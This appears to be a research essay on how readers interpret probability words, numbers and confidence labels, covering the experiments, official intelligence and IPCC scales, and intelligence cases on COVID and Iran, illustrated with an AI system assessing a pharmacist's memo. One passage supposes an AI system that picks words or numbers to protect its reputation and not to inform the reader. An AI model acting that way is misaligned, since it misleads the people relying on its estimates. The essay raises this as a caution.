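People often use negative phrases to contradict someone. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) had earlier found that people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, and as "a chance" if someone had just estimated 10%. A listener who hears only "unlikely" may therefore assume that somebody else had put the probability higher. This would explain why half the participants in the table thought the scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues.

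Juanchich and colleagues then tested the phrases in newspaper headlines, where there is no opponent to contradict. They asked 414 people how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the projection in the headline and how solid the evidence for it was. For a temperature rise in Australia, people gave much lower ratings on both questions when the headline said "it is unlikely" than when it said "there is a small possibility". For a fall in rainfall in Africa, the difference was small for agreement and could have been due to chance for evidence.

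In a further experiment, 802 people read a projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, about warming reaching 3°C. The average estimate of how many scientists in 100 would agree was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Rewording the projection to say that warming was "likely" not to reach 3°C did not raise the estimate, which averaged 40.

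Participants' existing beliefs about the climate may explain some of this effect. Someone who expects strong warming will think that few scientists would back a statement whose main message is that it won't happen. The last experiment in the series supports this explanation, because the effect on perceived agreement shrank or disappeared when the projected change was larger than participants expected. The wording did not affect how worried people were about the 3°C projection, but in the last experiment "unlikely" reduced concern.

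Even with these limits, the headline experiment shows that readers can mistake direct uncertainty for indirect uncertainty, since some took "unlikely" as a sign of poor evidence. By extension, a pharmacist who reads "the batch is unlikely to be bad" might conclude that the memo is weak, even if the AI system found nothing wrong with the memo.

Calling a claim certain can also suggest that someone disputes it. Teigen reports that people trusted the plain statement "Jack has two cars" more than being told it was certain that he had two cars. He suggests that mentioning certainty implies that someone has questioned the claim, and turns a fact into a judgment. "It is certain that this memo is genuine" might therefore worry a pharmacist who had never thought of forgery.

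### Tact

A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may call it "possibly" malignant to soften the news. Linguists who study politeness explain such hedges as a way to protect "face", a person's public self-image, which a blunt statement can damage. A patient who recognises the hedge as tact will judge malignancy more likely than "possibly" suggests.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked people to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. People inferred a higher probability for deafness. They were also more likely to think the doctor had said "possibly" to be tactful when the condition was deafness, and those who thought so gave higher probabilities. Holtgraves and Perdew (2016) examined the same connection between politeness and uncertainty words in conversations that threatened someone's social image. Other studies have found that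 patients often recognise a doctor's understatement, but that those who take it literally can be misled.

The idea that speakers hedge to protect themselves has less support. In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota discuss an experiment in which basketball experts predicted games for an audience. The experts didn't use words instead of numbers any more often when listeners had money at stake, even though they would have had more reason to fear blame. Tact is a more plausible motive. Juanchich and Sirota point out that "I may have to let you go" is a natural way to warn an employee, unlike "there is a 25% chance that I have to let you go."

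Two readers who agree on what a hedge would mean literally and what it would mean as politeness could still disagree about how likely the writer is to be polite, and so draw different probabilities from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I'm not sure this is right" implies a 40% chance that the memo is wrong if meant literally, and a 90% chance if meant as a tactful way to say "this is wrong". A reader who thinks the two meanings equally likely would put the chance that the memo is wrong at 65%. A reader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the writer is being tactful would put it at 45%.

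Courtesy can also have the opposite effect. If an AI system adds "I'm not sure this is right" to every reply, the pharmacist may see it as routine modesty and ignore it. Readers may not expect a machine to be tactful, so neither effect is certain to occur with the first-person hedges that chatbots use. If readers do expect tact, they should be most likely to read a hedge as politeness when they wrote the document themselves, because criticism would then be personal. A researcher who asks about their own draft has more face to lose than a pharmacist who asks about a laboratory's memo.

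### Graver and commoner events

The result for deafness is an example of the severity effect, in which people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Deafness is rarer than insomnia, so participants guided by how common the conditions were would have given deafness the lower number. Tact can't be the whole explanation, because Harris and Corner (2011) also found a severity effect with environmental hazards, where the news doesn't reflect on the listener and there is little reason to soften it. Another possible cause is caution, since underestimating a serious danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

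An event's base rate, or how common it is, separately affects how people interpret a probability phrase. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) asked people to put numbers on such phrases in forecasts of common or rare events, such as snow in December or in October. People generally gave the same phrase a higher number when the event was common, though the difference was smaller for low-probability phrases.

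Readers who adjust the probability a hedge conveys to reflect how common the event is risk counting the same information twice. A forecaster who calls snow "likely" has already taken the month into account, so a listener who raises the probability because it is December counts the month twice. The adjustment makes sense only if the listener knows something the forecaster doesn't.

Both effects could distort how readers interpret doubt about a document. A pharmacist might take "This memo may be forged" to mean a higher probability if the memo is about a cancer drug than if it is about a hand cream, and if the hospital received two forgeries last month than if it has never seen any. In the second case, the higher probability is right if the AI system didn't know about the earlier forgeries. These are also inferences, and they suggest that the writer should say which background facts the estimate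 takes into account.

### Credit and blame for a forecast

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017, 2018) found that when an improbable event occurred, forecasters who had given it a "20%" chance kept more credibility than those who had called it "unlikely". The studies tested only cases where the less probable outcome happened, so they give limited support for using numbers.

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) also tested forecasts that turned out right. They asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely", was "likely", had "about a 20% chance" or had "about a 70% chance". In the story, participants invested if the probability was high and stayed out if it was low, then learned whether the shares had risen. They rated how accurate the forecast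 was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel repeated the experiment with 601 people, changing the numbers to 25% and 75%.

When the adviser gave a low probability and the shares rose, the adviser kept more credibility with a number than with a word, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the shares fell, as the forecast had implied, the adviser had more credibility with the word, by 0.80 and 0.46. The format made no difference for high probabilities. Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice that participants inferred. "Unlikely" implies "don't buy", so the adviser gets credit or blame depending on what happens. "A 20% chance" of a large gain is less clear as advice, because some investors would take it. They cite Bilgin and Brenner (2013), who found that an event's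 base rate affects how people interpret low numbers more than high ones.

In the second experiment, participants also rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. "Unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and "about a 25% chance" did the reverse, each by about half a standard deviation. "Likely" and "about a 75% chance" showed the same pattern much more weakly. One sentence in the paper's results says the number gave the clearer recommendation at low probabilities, but the discussion says the word did, so the comparison within each format is safer evidence.

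Credibility was higher when a clear recommendation proved right and lower when it proved wrong, with a correlation of 0.60. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for this, credibility was almost unrelated to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

The verbal and numerical forecasts didn't convey the same probability. Participants in the second experiment took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, compared with 19% in Kucharski's quiz, though some may have misread the question or answered carelessly. This mismatch makes it harder to explain the result by probability alone, because when the shares rose, an adviser understood to mean 48% was closer to the truth than one who said 25%, but still lost more credibility. More serious limits are that both experiments used a single story about a possible profit, and that only the numerical forecasts contained the word "chance", which may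 itself sound encouraging.

By the same reasoning, an AI system that called the memo "unlikely to be genuine" would lose more trust if the memo proved genuine than one that gave it "about a 25% chance", and would gain more if the memo proved forged. A system that chose its wording to protect its reputation would then have reason to use words when it expected to be right and numbers when it didn't, which would not help the reader.

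### A number with the evidence beside it

Writers rarely give a probability alone. An intelligence report usually also gives the evidence in a narrative, and an AI system that doubts a document will normally describe what looks wrong. Dieckmann's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), examined whether readers still use the probability when they also have the narrative.

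In one study, 305 people from around Eugene, Oregon, read a simulated report about a possible attack in Washington, D.C. Half saw only a summary, and the rest first read a narrative of the evidence. The report gave the chance of an attack as either 5% or 20%, expressed as a percentage, a percentage with a range, a frequency such as "5 out of 100", or a phrase ("highly unlikely" or "fairly unlikely"). Participants then rated the risk from 0 to 10, and later studies in the same dissertation asked about likelihood directly. Overall, the narrative influenced judgments of risk and likelihood more than the stated likelihood did, although people found reports with numbers more useful. The better readers were at handling numbers, the more they used the stated likelihood and the less they relied on the narrative.

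*The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports two studies on the same question. Slides from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, describe a study in which 58 people read three such reports, with stated chances of 1%, 5% and 10%. The less numerate participants' ratings of likelihood didn't follow the stated chances, and depended more on what they thought of the narrative. This is striking because 91% of the sample were graduate students. But all three chances were low, so treating them alike as "small" wasn't a gross error.

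Leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem. When Dieckmann gave 17 graduate students the narratives alone and asked for the lowest and highest reasonable probability, some gave ranges around 20–70% and others gave 0–0.01%.

Readers may also repeat a number correctly but then act on the story. *The narrative bias revisited* reports experiments in which narratives had their strongest effect on a non-numerical rating of risk, which best predicted what people intended to do. Answers on two probability scales mainly followed the statistics. A test that measures only readers' probability estimates could therefore miss most of a narrative's influence.

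Suppose an AI system puts the chance of forgery at 10% and then describes a blurred logo, an odd date and an unfamiliar signature. If the findings of these studies extend to this case, many readers would be more worried than 10% warrants, because they would count the three signs on top of an estimate that already includes them. The pharmacist still needs to know about the signs to check them, so a possible remedy, which these experiments didn't test, is to write "taking all of this into account, I put the chance of forgery at about 10%".

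### Readers who want advice as well as a number

Teigen objects to treating such effects as flaws. He thinks researchers are wrong to regard words as poor substitutes for numbers, because "language is richer and sometimes more efficient and precise than numbers". For Marianne, who has to decide whether to try the treatment, "some possibility" gives guidance that "30%" does not. Juanchich and Sirota describe a similar theory, in which people choose words because words convey an attitude as well as a probability. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low-probability dangers, but they accept that a negative phrase is right for a claim that readers can safely disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

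The objection is a good one when the writer knows what the reader has at stake. A doctor who has discussed a patient's priorities can reasonably choose wording that favours one option. But people tend to prefer numbers as readers, even though they prefer words as speakers. Advice implied by wording is also hard to question, because the writer can deny having given any. Collins and Mandel therefore recommend giving the forecast in numbers and the advice separately, as an explicit, reasoned argument.

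Implied advice could do harm in the pharmacist's case. Suppose the chance of a bad batch is 20%, twice the pharmacist's 10% limit for withdrawing one. "The batch is unlikely to be bad" is accurate, but it suggests dispensing the medicine. "There is some chance that the batch is bad" suggests the safer course, but it would suggest the same at 5%, when the pharmacist would want to dispense. An AI system that doesn't know the 10% limit can't tell which phrase gives the right advice. It could instead write "I put the chance of a bad batch at about 20%; if that is more than you would accept, hold the batch until the laboratory has confirmed the result".

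## Experiments on official probability scales

Some organisations try to settle what probability words mean by issuing a translation table for their writers to use. American intelligence analysts use the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The table has seven bands and two sets of terms, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". The directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets, and those who do must add a note that the terms express the same probability. It also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

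Other organisations define the same words differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists the IPCC's cut-offs for climate projections. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) gives the table that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. Where the wording differs from the American terms, the nearest equivalent is in quotation marks.

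| American terms | American directive | IPCC | Defence Intelligence, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | under 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | under 10% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% ("highly unlikely") |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | under 33% | 15–20% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | over 50% ("more likely than not") | 25–50% ("realistic possibility") |
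| Likely; probable | 55–80% | over 66% | 55–70% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | over 90% | 75–85% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | over 99% ("virtually certain") | over 90% |

The American table still seems to be in force. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed the January 2015 directive with no successor. ODNI's official list of the same name also included it, but on an archived page with a notice that the policies were under review. The IPCC's figures are from 2019. British intelligence has redefined at least one of its terms since 2015. "Realistic possibility" now officially means 40–50%.

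### Gaps, overlaps and end points

The American bands cover every probability from 1% to 99%, but neighbouring bands share their boundaries, so the pharmacist's 55% chance of a bad batch is both a "roughly even chance" and "likely". The directive has no terms for probabilities below 1% or above 99%, so an analyst can't use it to distinguish a risk of one in 200 from one in 10,000.

Defence Intelligence left gaps of five percentage points between adjacent probability bands. An analyst who put a probability at 52% or 88% had no word for it and had to round up or down. Such gaps keep neighbouring terms distinct, but they also encourage writers to change an estimate to fit the available terms.

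The IPCC's ranges overlap. An event with a 95% chance is "very likely", but it is also "likely" and "more likely than not". Wintle and colleagues point out that the official range for "likely", 66% to 100%, isn't intuitive. In conversation, someone who calls an event "likely" usually implies that "very likely" would be too strong, so readers will tend to take it to mean at most about 90%. The way the panel prints its ranges may add to the problem. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, readers' estimates stayed closer to the middle of the scale when the range for "likely" was printed as "> 66%" than as "66–100%".

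Because of these differences, the same number can be described by different words. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" in the American table and "unlikely" in the other two. A 79% chance was "very likely" for Defence Intelligence and is "likely" for the Americans and the IPCC. Ho and colleagues found it startling that two close allies disagreed about every phrase, and noted that neither country had based its table on systematic research.

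### Four ways of showing the American ranges

Wintle and colleagues tested whether the directive's table changes what readers understand. They gave 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from published American intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

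One group saw only the words. A second group could click a link to the table, and a third could see the range by holding the mouse over the word. The fourth group saw the range in brackets inside the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 59% | 32% |
| Link to the table | 64% | 39% |
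| Range on mouse-over | 65% | 40% |
| Range in brackets | 82% | 66% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half the people with the link clicked it, and those who did looked up an average of two sentences out of eight. The instructions had told the third group about the mouse-over, but just under half reported using it, for four or five sentences on average.

The fourth group had the answer printed beside the word, so its 82% shows only that most people will accept a definition placed in front of them, not that they would use it in a decision. Some participants whose estimates fell outside the printed range were probably careless, while others may have answered with what they believed about the subject. People who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the directive, though the correlation was only 0.25.

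The 59% for words alone is high partly because the American bands are wide and mostly fit ordinary usage. In Kucharski's quiz, the average for "likely" was well inside the official band, and the average for "unlikely" was one point below its band. Wintle's participants also agreed least with the directive on "unlikely".

Their best estimates also varied much more for the negative words, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and 13 for their positive counterparts. The quiz results showed hardly any such difference. One possible reason is that some participants read "very unlikely" as a confident prediction that the event would not happen, and gave a high number to express that confidence.

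### The climate reports

Wintle and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier ones by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, who used sentences from IPCC reports. In one of the earlier experiments, 21% of readers' best estimates fell inside the panel's range when they saw the probability word alone, 19% when they also had the table, and 30% when the range was in brackets. In another, average agreement was 27% with a link to the table, which readers followed about one time in eight, and 40% with brackets. Giving the range in brackets also worked better in samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages.

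These figures are much lower than those for the American directive, although the same format worked best. Readers' estimates are less likely to fall within the IPCC's outer bands, because "very likely" starts at 90% and most people also use the phrase for lower probabilities. Readers also gave estimates close to 50% for the milder words. In one experiment, the average estimate was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely".

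Budescu and colleagues also found that readers' interpretations varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between readers' political orientation and their best estimates of the probabilities expressed in the intelligence sentences. But they asked only whether people were liberal or conservative, which may have little to do with views on Afghanistan.

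### Fitting the table to its readers

Ho and colleagues instead kept the words and changed their probability ranges to match how people already understood them. For the climate terms, they used estimates from more than 300 Americans to find the probability that separates each phrase from the next. One method used only people's best estimates. The other built a membership function from each person's lowest, best and highest values, then assigned each probability to the phrase that fitted it best on average.

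The membership method put "very unlikely" at 0–15%, "unlikely" at 15–40%, "likely" at 40–75% and "very likely" at 75–100%. Ho and colleagues then checked these ranges against the answers of British and Australian readers. The new ranges contained 50% of the British best estimates and 45% of the Australian ones, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges. The comparison favored the IPCC's ranges, because the readers had been able to consult the IPCC table.

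The new ranges have drawbacks. The range for "likely" starts at 40%, so a writer could apply the word to something that will probably not happen. Readers' estimates tend to drift towards the middle, and so does a table fitted to them. Half of the estimates still fell outside the new ranges, because no single range can fit readers who disagree with one another.

In the second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities fitted eight phrases, and Ho and colleagues tested the resulting ranges on 27 British analysts. The ranges from the membership method agreed with 79% of the British judgments, against 53% for the American table and 56% for the British one. For most phrases, the British analysts' own usage was closer to the American table than to the Defence Intelligence table. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap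 is wide.

The Canadians' ratings also suggest that official tables have too many grades. The best-fitting probability averaged 83% for "very likely" and 84% for "almost certainly", although the directive puts these phrases in different bands. At the other end, it averaged 23% for "remote chance" and 19% for "very unlikely", the reverse of their order in the directive. Ho and colleagues treated each pair as synonyms.

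A former analyst makes a similar complaint in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The analyst wrote and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and proposes four bands instead of seven. Fewer bands may well help, but one of the proposed terms is "possible", for 30–50%, which is an especially poor choice because readers interpret the word so differently.

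### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data from Wintle's experiment with their more lenient measure of overlap, and the brackets still performed better. In a separate experiment the same year, they tested whether a sentence that contains the range also needs the probability word.

About 1,200 Americans and Canadians saw a NATO table in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word, as a word followed by its range, or as the range alone. Participants' best estimates fell inside the official range 40% of the time with the word alone and 69% of the time with the range, whether or not the word was included.

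The participants who saw only a word did badly, even though they had just read the table. Their median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 37% of them answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. Many probably used 50% to mean that they didn't know. The story may also have prompted this answer, because the forecast concerned half of the civilians, and "half" was the closest thing to a percentage in the word-only version of the sentence.

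This experiment suggests that tables fail only partly because readers don't look at them. Participants could look at the table again just before they answered, and in the word-only group, those who did so agreed with it better than those who didn't. But they still did worse than people who had the range in the sentence. Some of the word-only participants had seen a table that listed the phrases in order without numbers, and their best estimates agreed with the official ranges about as well as those of people who had seen the full table.

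The two researchers concluded that organisations should use numbers without the words. Ho and colleagues prefer to combine them, partly because readers differ in which they like. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either format if the only goal is for readers to agree on the meaning. The argument for dropping the words is that they have side effects, such as the advice that "unlikely" implies. However, some readers find a bare percentage cold or hard to follow, which is the argument for keeping the words.

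A range in brackets can also mislead. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word "likely" and is the same for every forecast, but a reader could easily take it for the forecaster's margin of error on this question. A forecaster who is sure that the chance is between 70% and 75% would have to print the same range as one who has only a vague idea.

### Objections to numbers

Many professionals resist using numbers to express likelihood. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Three days after ODNI's director signed the directive in January 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser derived predictions from such concerns and tested them on 407 national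 security officials, most of them American military officers, and about 3,000 people online.

#### False precision

A figure such as 65% may look like the result of a measurement, leading decision-makers to rely on it too heavily. If so, numbers should make them more willing to support risky action and less willing to wait for more information. To test this, Friedman and colleagues presented participants with a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. Some participants saw the chances in words and others in percentages, and all used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting.

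Numbers did not increase support for action. In the main sample of 208 officials, support was 0.1 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 0.45 points lower online. In a second sample of 199 officials, who each read only one version of the hostage story, support was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 without them. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for more information, by nearly a point.

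The way the experiment converted words into numbers may explain much of the fall. It divided the scale into seven equal parts and used the middle of each, so "likely" became 65% and "very likely" became 80%. People usually take both phrases to mean more than that, and Mosteller and Youtz's averages are 69% and 85%. In the hostage story, it was "likely" that the hostages were in the building and, if they were, "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive. The chance of success was therefore 52% (0.65 × 0.80) with the experiment's numbers, compared with 59% using Mosteller and Youtz's averages. By the same conversion rule, the "unlikely" risk to civilians would become 35%, more than double the 16% that people usually understand by the word. The officials who saw numbers may therefore have been considering a worse plan than those who saw words.

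The results therefore don't establish that numbers make people cautious, and the conversion would also have hidden a small push towards action. But they don't support the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. In both versions of the hostage story, the analysts also stressed that their judgments were subjective and their information was incomplete, so the findings for that story apply to numbers with such a warning and might not hold for a bare "65%".

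#### Difficulty

Another objection is that people think about uncertainty in words, so giving a number is like speaking a second language. Friedman and colleagues tested this by having participants judge 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Participants answered with either a percentage or one of seven terms. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Someone who gives 80% to a false statement scores 0.64, and someone who gives 95% scores 0.90.

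Participants who used percentages did worse than those who used words, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. The cause was overconfidence. The officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The difference in performance disappeared once the analysis allowed for the harm done by extreme answers. It was also concentrated among the weakest performers, with no reliable difference in the better half of each sample.

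The size of the gap depends on what the words meant to the people who chose them. When Friedman and colleagues converted the words using Mosteller and Youtz's averages, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% online. They suspect that training would reduce it further, since other researchers have found that an hour's instruction makes forecasters less overconfident. This is still the best evidence in favour of words, but it concerns the person making the estimate, so it doesn't justify withholding a number the writer already has.

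In both Wintle's experiment and the NATO one, the people who were worst with numbers were also worst at reading words as the official table defines them. Organisations sometimes justify using words by saying that many readers can't handle numbers, but this result weakens that argument. To use the table, those readers still have to translate each word into a number.

#### Fear of being scored

An analyst who wrote "likely" can later claim to have meant only a little over half. That is harder after writing "80%", because others can check the number. Friedman and colleagues therefore considered whether people who had to give numbers would play safe by staying near 50%. They found the opposite, but their participants were answering a survey and had no reputation at stake. In a more relevant experiment by Collins and Mandel, using numbers protected a forecaster's credibility in some cases and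 reduced it in others.

Vague words can also help a writer who wants to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) describes one experiment in which people reported probabilities to others online, and another in which academic researchers reported the results of economics papers to government policymakers. In both, the senders used words strategically when they had an incentive to influence the reader. An analyst could do the same while following the American directive, by calling a 56% probability "likely", which the average person in Kucharski's quiz would take to mean 73%.

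Resistance to numbers may fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose director, Alan Barnes, had analysts add numbers to their probability terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The staff objected at first because percentages might look scientifically calculated. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments, but he was describing his own reform and had no comparison group.

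### A reply with no table to hand

People reading a chat reply have no table that translates its probability words into percentages, and usually don't know that such tables exist. An AI system could therefore follow Directive 203 exactly and still be misunderstood. Under the directive, it could call a 40% chance of a bad batch "unlikely", but about nine in ten people in Kucharski's quiz put that word at 30% or lower. Linking to a table, or showing the range only when readers click or hover over the word, would help only a little, since most people in Wintle's experiment never looked.

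The sentence itself therefore has to state the probability, and it should give the system's own estimate because an official band is less precise. Under the directive, the system could describe the pharmacist's 55% as either "a roughly even chance (45–55%)" or "likely (55–80%)". The first suggests a probability below the system's estimate and the second one above it, and the pharmacist may take either range for a margin of error. "About 55%" avoids both problems. Ho and colleagues warn that readers can take a plain number to mean "at least" or "at most", so the "about" is worth keeping. Any range the system adds should be for this particular batch.

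The reply can also address false precision, as the analysts in the hostage story did, by explaining what kind of number it gives: "I'd put the chance that this batch is bad at about 55%. That is a rough judgment based on the memo and the plant's past record, not a test result."

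## How "low confidence" in intelligence judgments has been read

A probability shows the pharmacist how likely the batch is to be bad, but not how well founded the estimate is. American intelligence analysts describe that separately, usually as high, moderate or low confidence. Under ODNI's Directive 203, the source of the American table of probability words, analysts should also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment. This confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. They must not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood.

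The directive doesn't define the difference between one confidence level and the next. But analysts following it should explain the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and, where appropriate, name developments that would change that uncertainty.

### A label without an agreed meaning

The National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence officers, reviewed the history of confidence levels in a paper that ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act. The paper's information runs to April 2019. Early uses of "confidence" mostly concerned figures. A 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics, for example, proposed showing how far readers could trust each number. Kent's essay on probability words doesn't discuss confidence. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried giving each judgment a percentage for its probability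 and a letter for confidence in the source material, then abandoned the practice. By 1984 probability and confidence had become mixed, and a committee on weapons and space systems produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood phrases with ranges of probability.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence levels without explaining them. It judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing those programmes, which turned out to be wrong. A reader could have taken this to mean that the claim was 90% likely, or that most analysts agreed it was more likely true than false. In 2004 Congress required regular checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty or confidence properly. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, told analysts to give their level of confidence and the basis for it, but didn't define the levels. Most agencies used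 the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

Senior officials who read the reports found them confusing, especially when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance to separate the two, and the 2015 directive adopted the rule. His guidance explained confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, based mainly on how far analysts trusted their sources. That explanation may have added to the confusion, because someone strongly convinced that an event will happen normally thinks it very probable.

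According to the university's paper, the new rule didn't end the disagreements. Agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. One analyst had suggested in an online discussion that analysts were trying to use one scale for ideas that needed at least two. The paper presents four options for readers to choose from: reinforce the levels with clear common criteria, refine the concept behind them, replace them with something else, or do nothing. It says that better guidance would probably not be enough, because the concept itself may be at fault.

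### "Almost certainly", with low confidence

The paper describes probability and confidence as "separate but not separable". In its two invented examples, it is plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but "nonsensical" to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade.

Whether the second pair is nonsensical depends on what confidence means. Suppose it means that new information is unlikely to change the judgment. An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, weighted by the chance of each. If it doesn't, they should change it now. At 97%, the middle of the directive's band for "almost certainly", the analyst's doubt after learning more must average 3%, so the chance that new information will lower the estimate to 50% or less is at most 6% (0.06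 × 0.5 = 0.03). An analyst who thinks such a drop is a real prospect shouldn't write "almost certainly". At 55%, the same calculation allows a chance of up to 90%. Low confidence in this sense is therefore much easier to reconcile with a middling probability than with an extreme one.

An analyst can think a judgment is very likely to be true and still have low confidence in it, if confidence means how much evidence the analyst has about the particular case. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) describe a briefing that Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no real doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the other parts of such a programme, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel, so he told the president,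 "I can only give this to you with low confidence." By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and that low confidence in a weapons programme made a strike very hard to justify. Bush learned from the label how far the judgment rested on inference, which he couldn't have learned from the probability alone.

### The CIA on the origin of COVID-19

On 25 January 2025, the CIA announced that it now judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely" than a natural one. It added that both explanations "remain plausible". CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the agency reached this view by re-examining existing intelligence. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, the CIA had previously said it couldn't decide, and its former director, William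 Burns, had asked for a clear determination.

The announcement put a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. The directive forbids this in analytic reports, though the rule may not cover a spokesperson's statement. "More likely" could mean anything from 51% upwards, and the statement gave no reason for the low confidence. Fortune (2025) wrote that the label suggested evidence that was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". Analysts need to look for more evidence if it is deficient, but to explain why the sources disagree if it is contradictory.

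The Daily Mail's headline began "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback's fact-check, *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?*, rated it misleading. The headline omitted both the likelihood and the confidence level, and so presented a comparison between two open possibilities as a fact. Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the finding that a laboratory leak was "the most plausible explanation", which is close to what the CIA had said. He then called for action "to make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world", which assumes the leak happened.

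Other outlets kept the doubt: CBS put "low confidence" in its full headline, and KSL kept "more likely". Nobody can yet check whether the judgment is correct, because the origin of the virus was still in dispute in July 2026, when Carlson (2026) reported in *Animal spillover?* that the debate had revived.

### The leaked report on Iran

In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. A leaked DIA report estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. According to Defense One's *US strike set back Iran's nuclear effort a few months* (2025), a senior DIA official called the report "a preliminary, low confidence assessment" and said the agency hadn't been able to inspect the sites. The White House press secretary called the assessment "flat-out wrong". According to Little Apple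 Post (2025), Trump called the intelligence "very inconclusive" but also said of the strike, "It was obliteration".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the fullest use of the label at a news conference on 26 June. In Iran Watch's transcript, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025), he lists the report's own warnings that its writers had finished it within a day and a half, hadn't coordinated it with other agencies, had low confidence in it, and had relied on "linchpin" assumptions, on which the whole conclusion depended. He contrasted the report with a statement in which the CIA cited a "historically reliable" source and said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

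These warnings were good reasons not to rely on the estimate of a few months, but they weren't evidence that the strikes had achieved more, since a hasty report can overstate damage as easily as understate it. Hegseth needed other evidence to rebut the estimate, and he offered some, including the CIA's statement and assessments by Israeli officials. But he also quoted the DIA report's judgment that the damage was probably severe, without treating it with the same caution.

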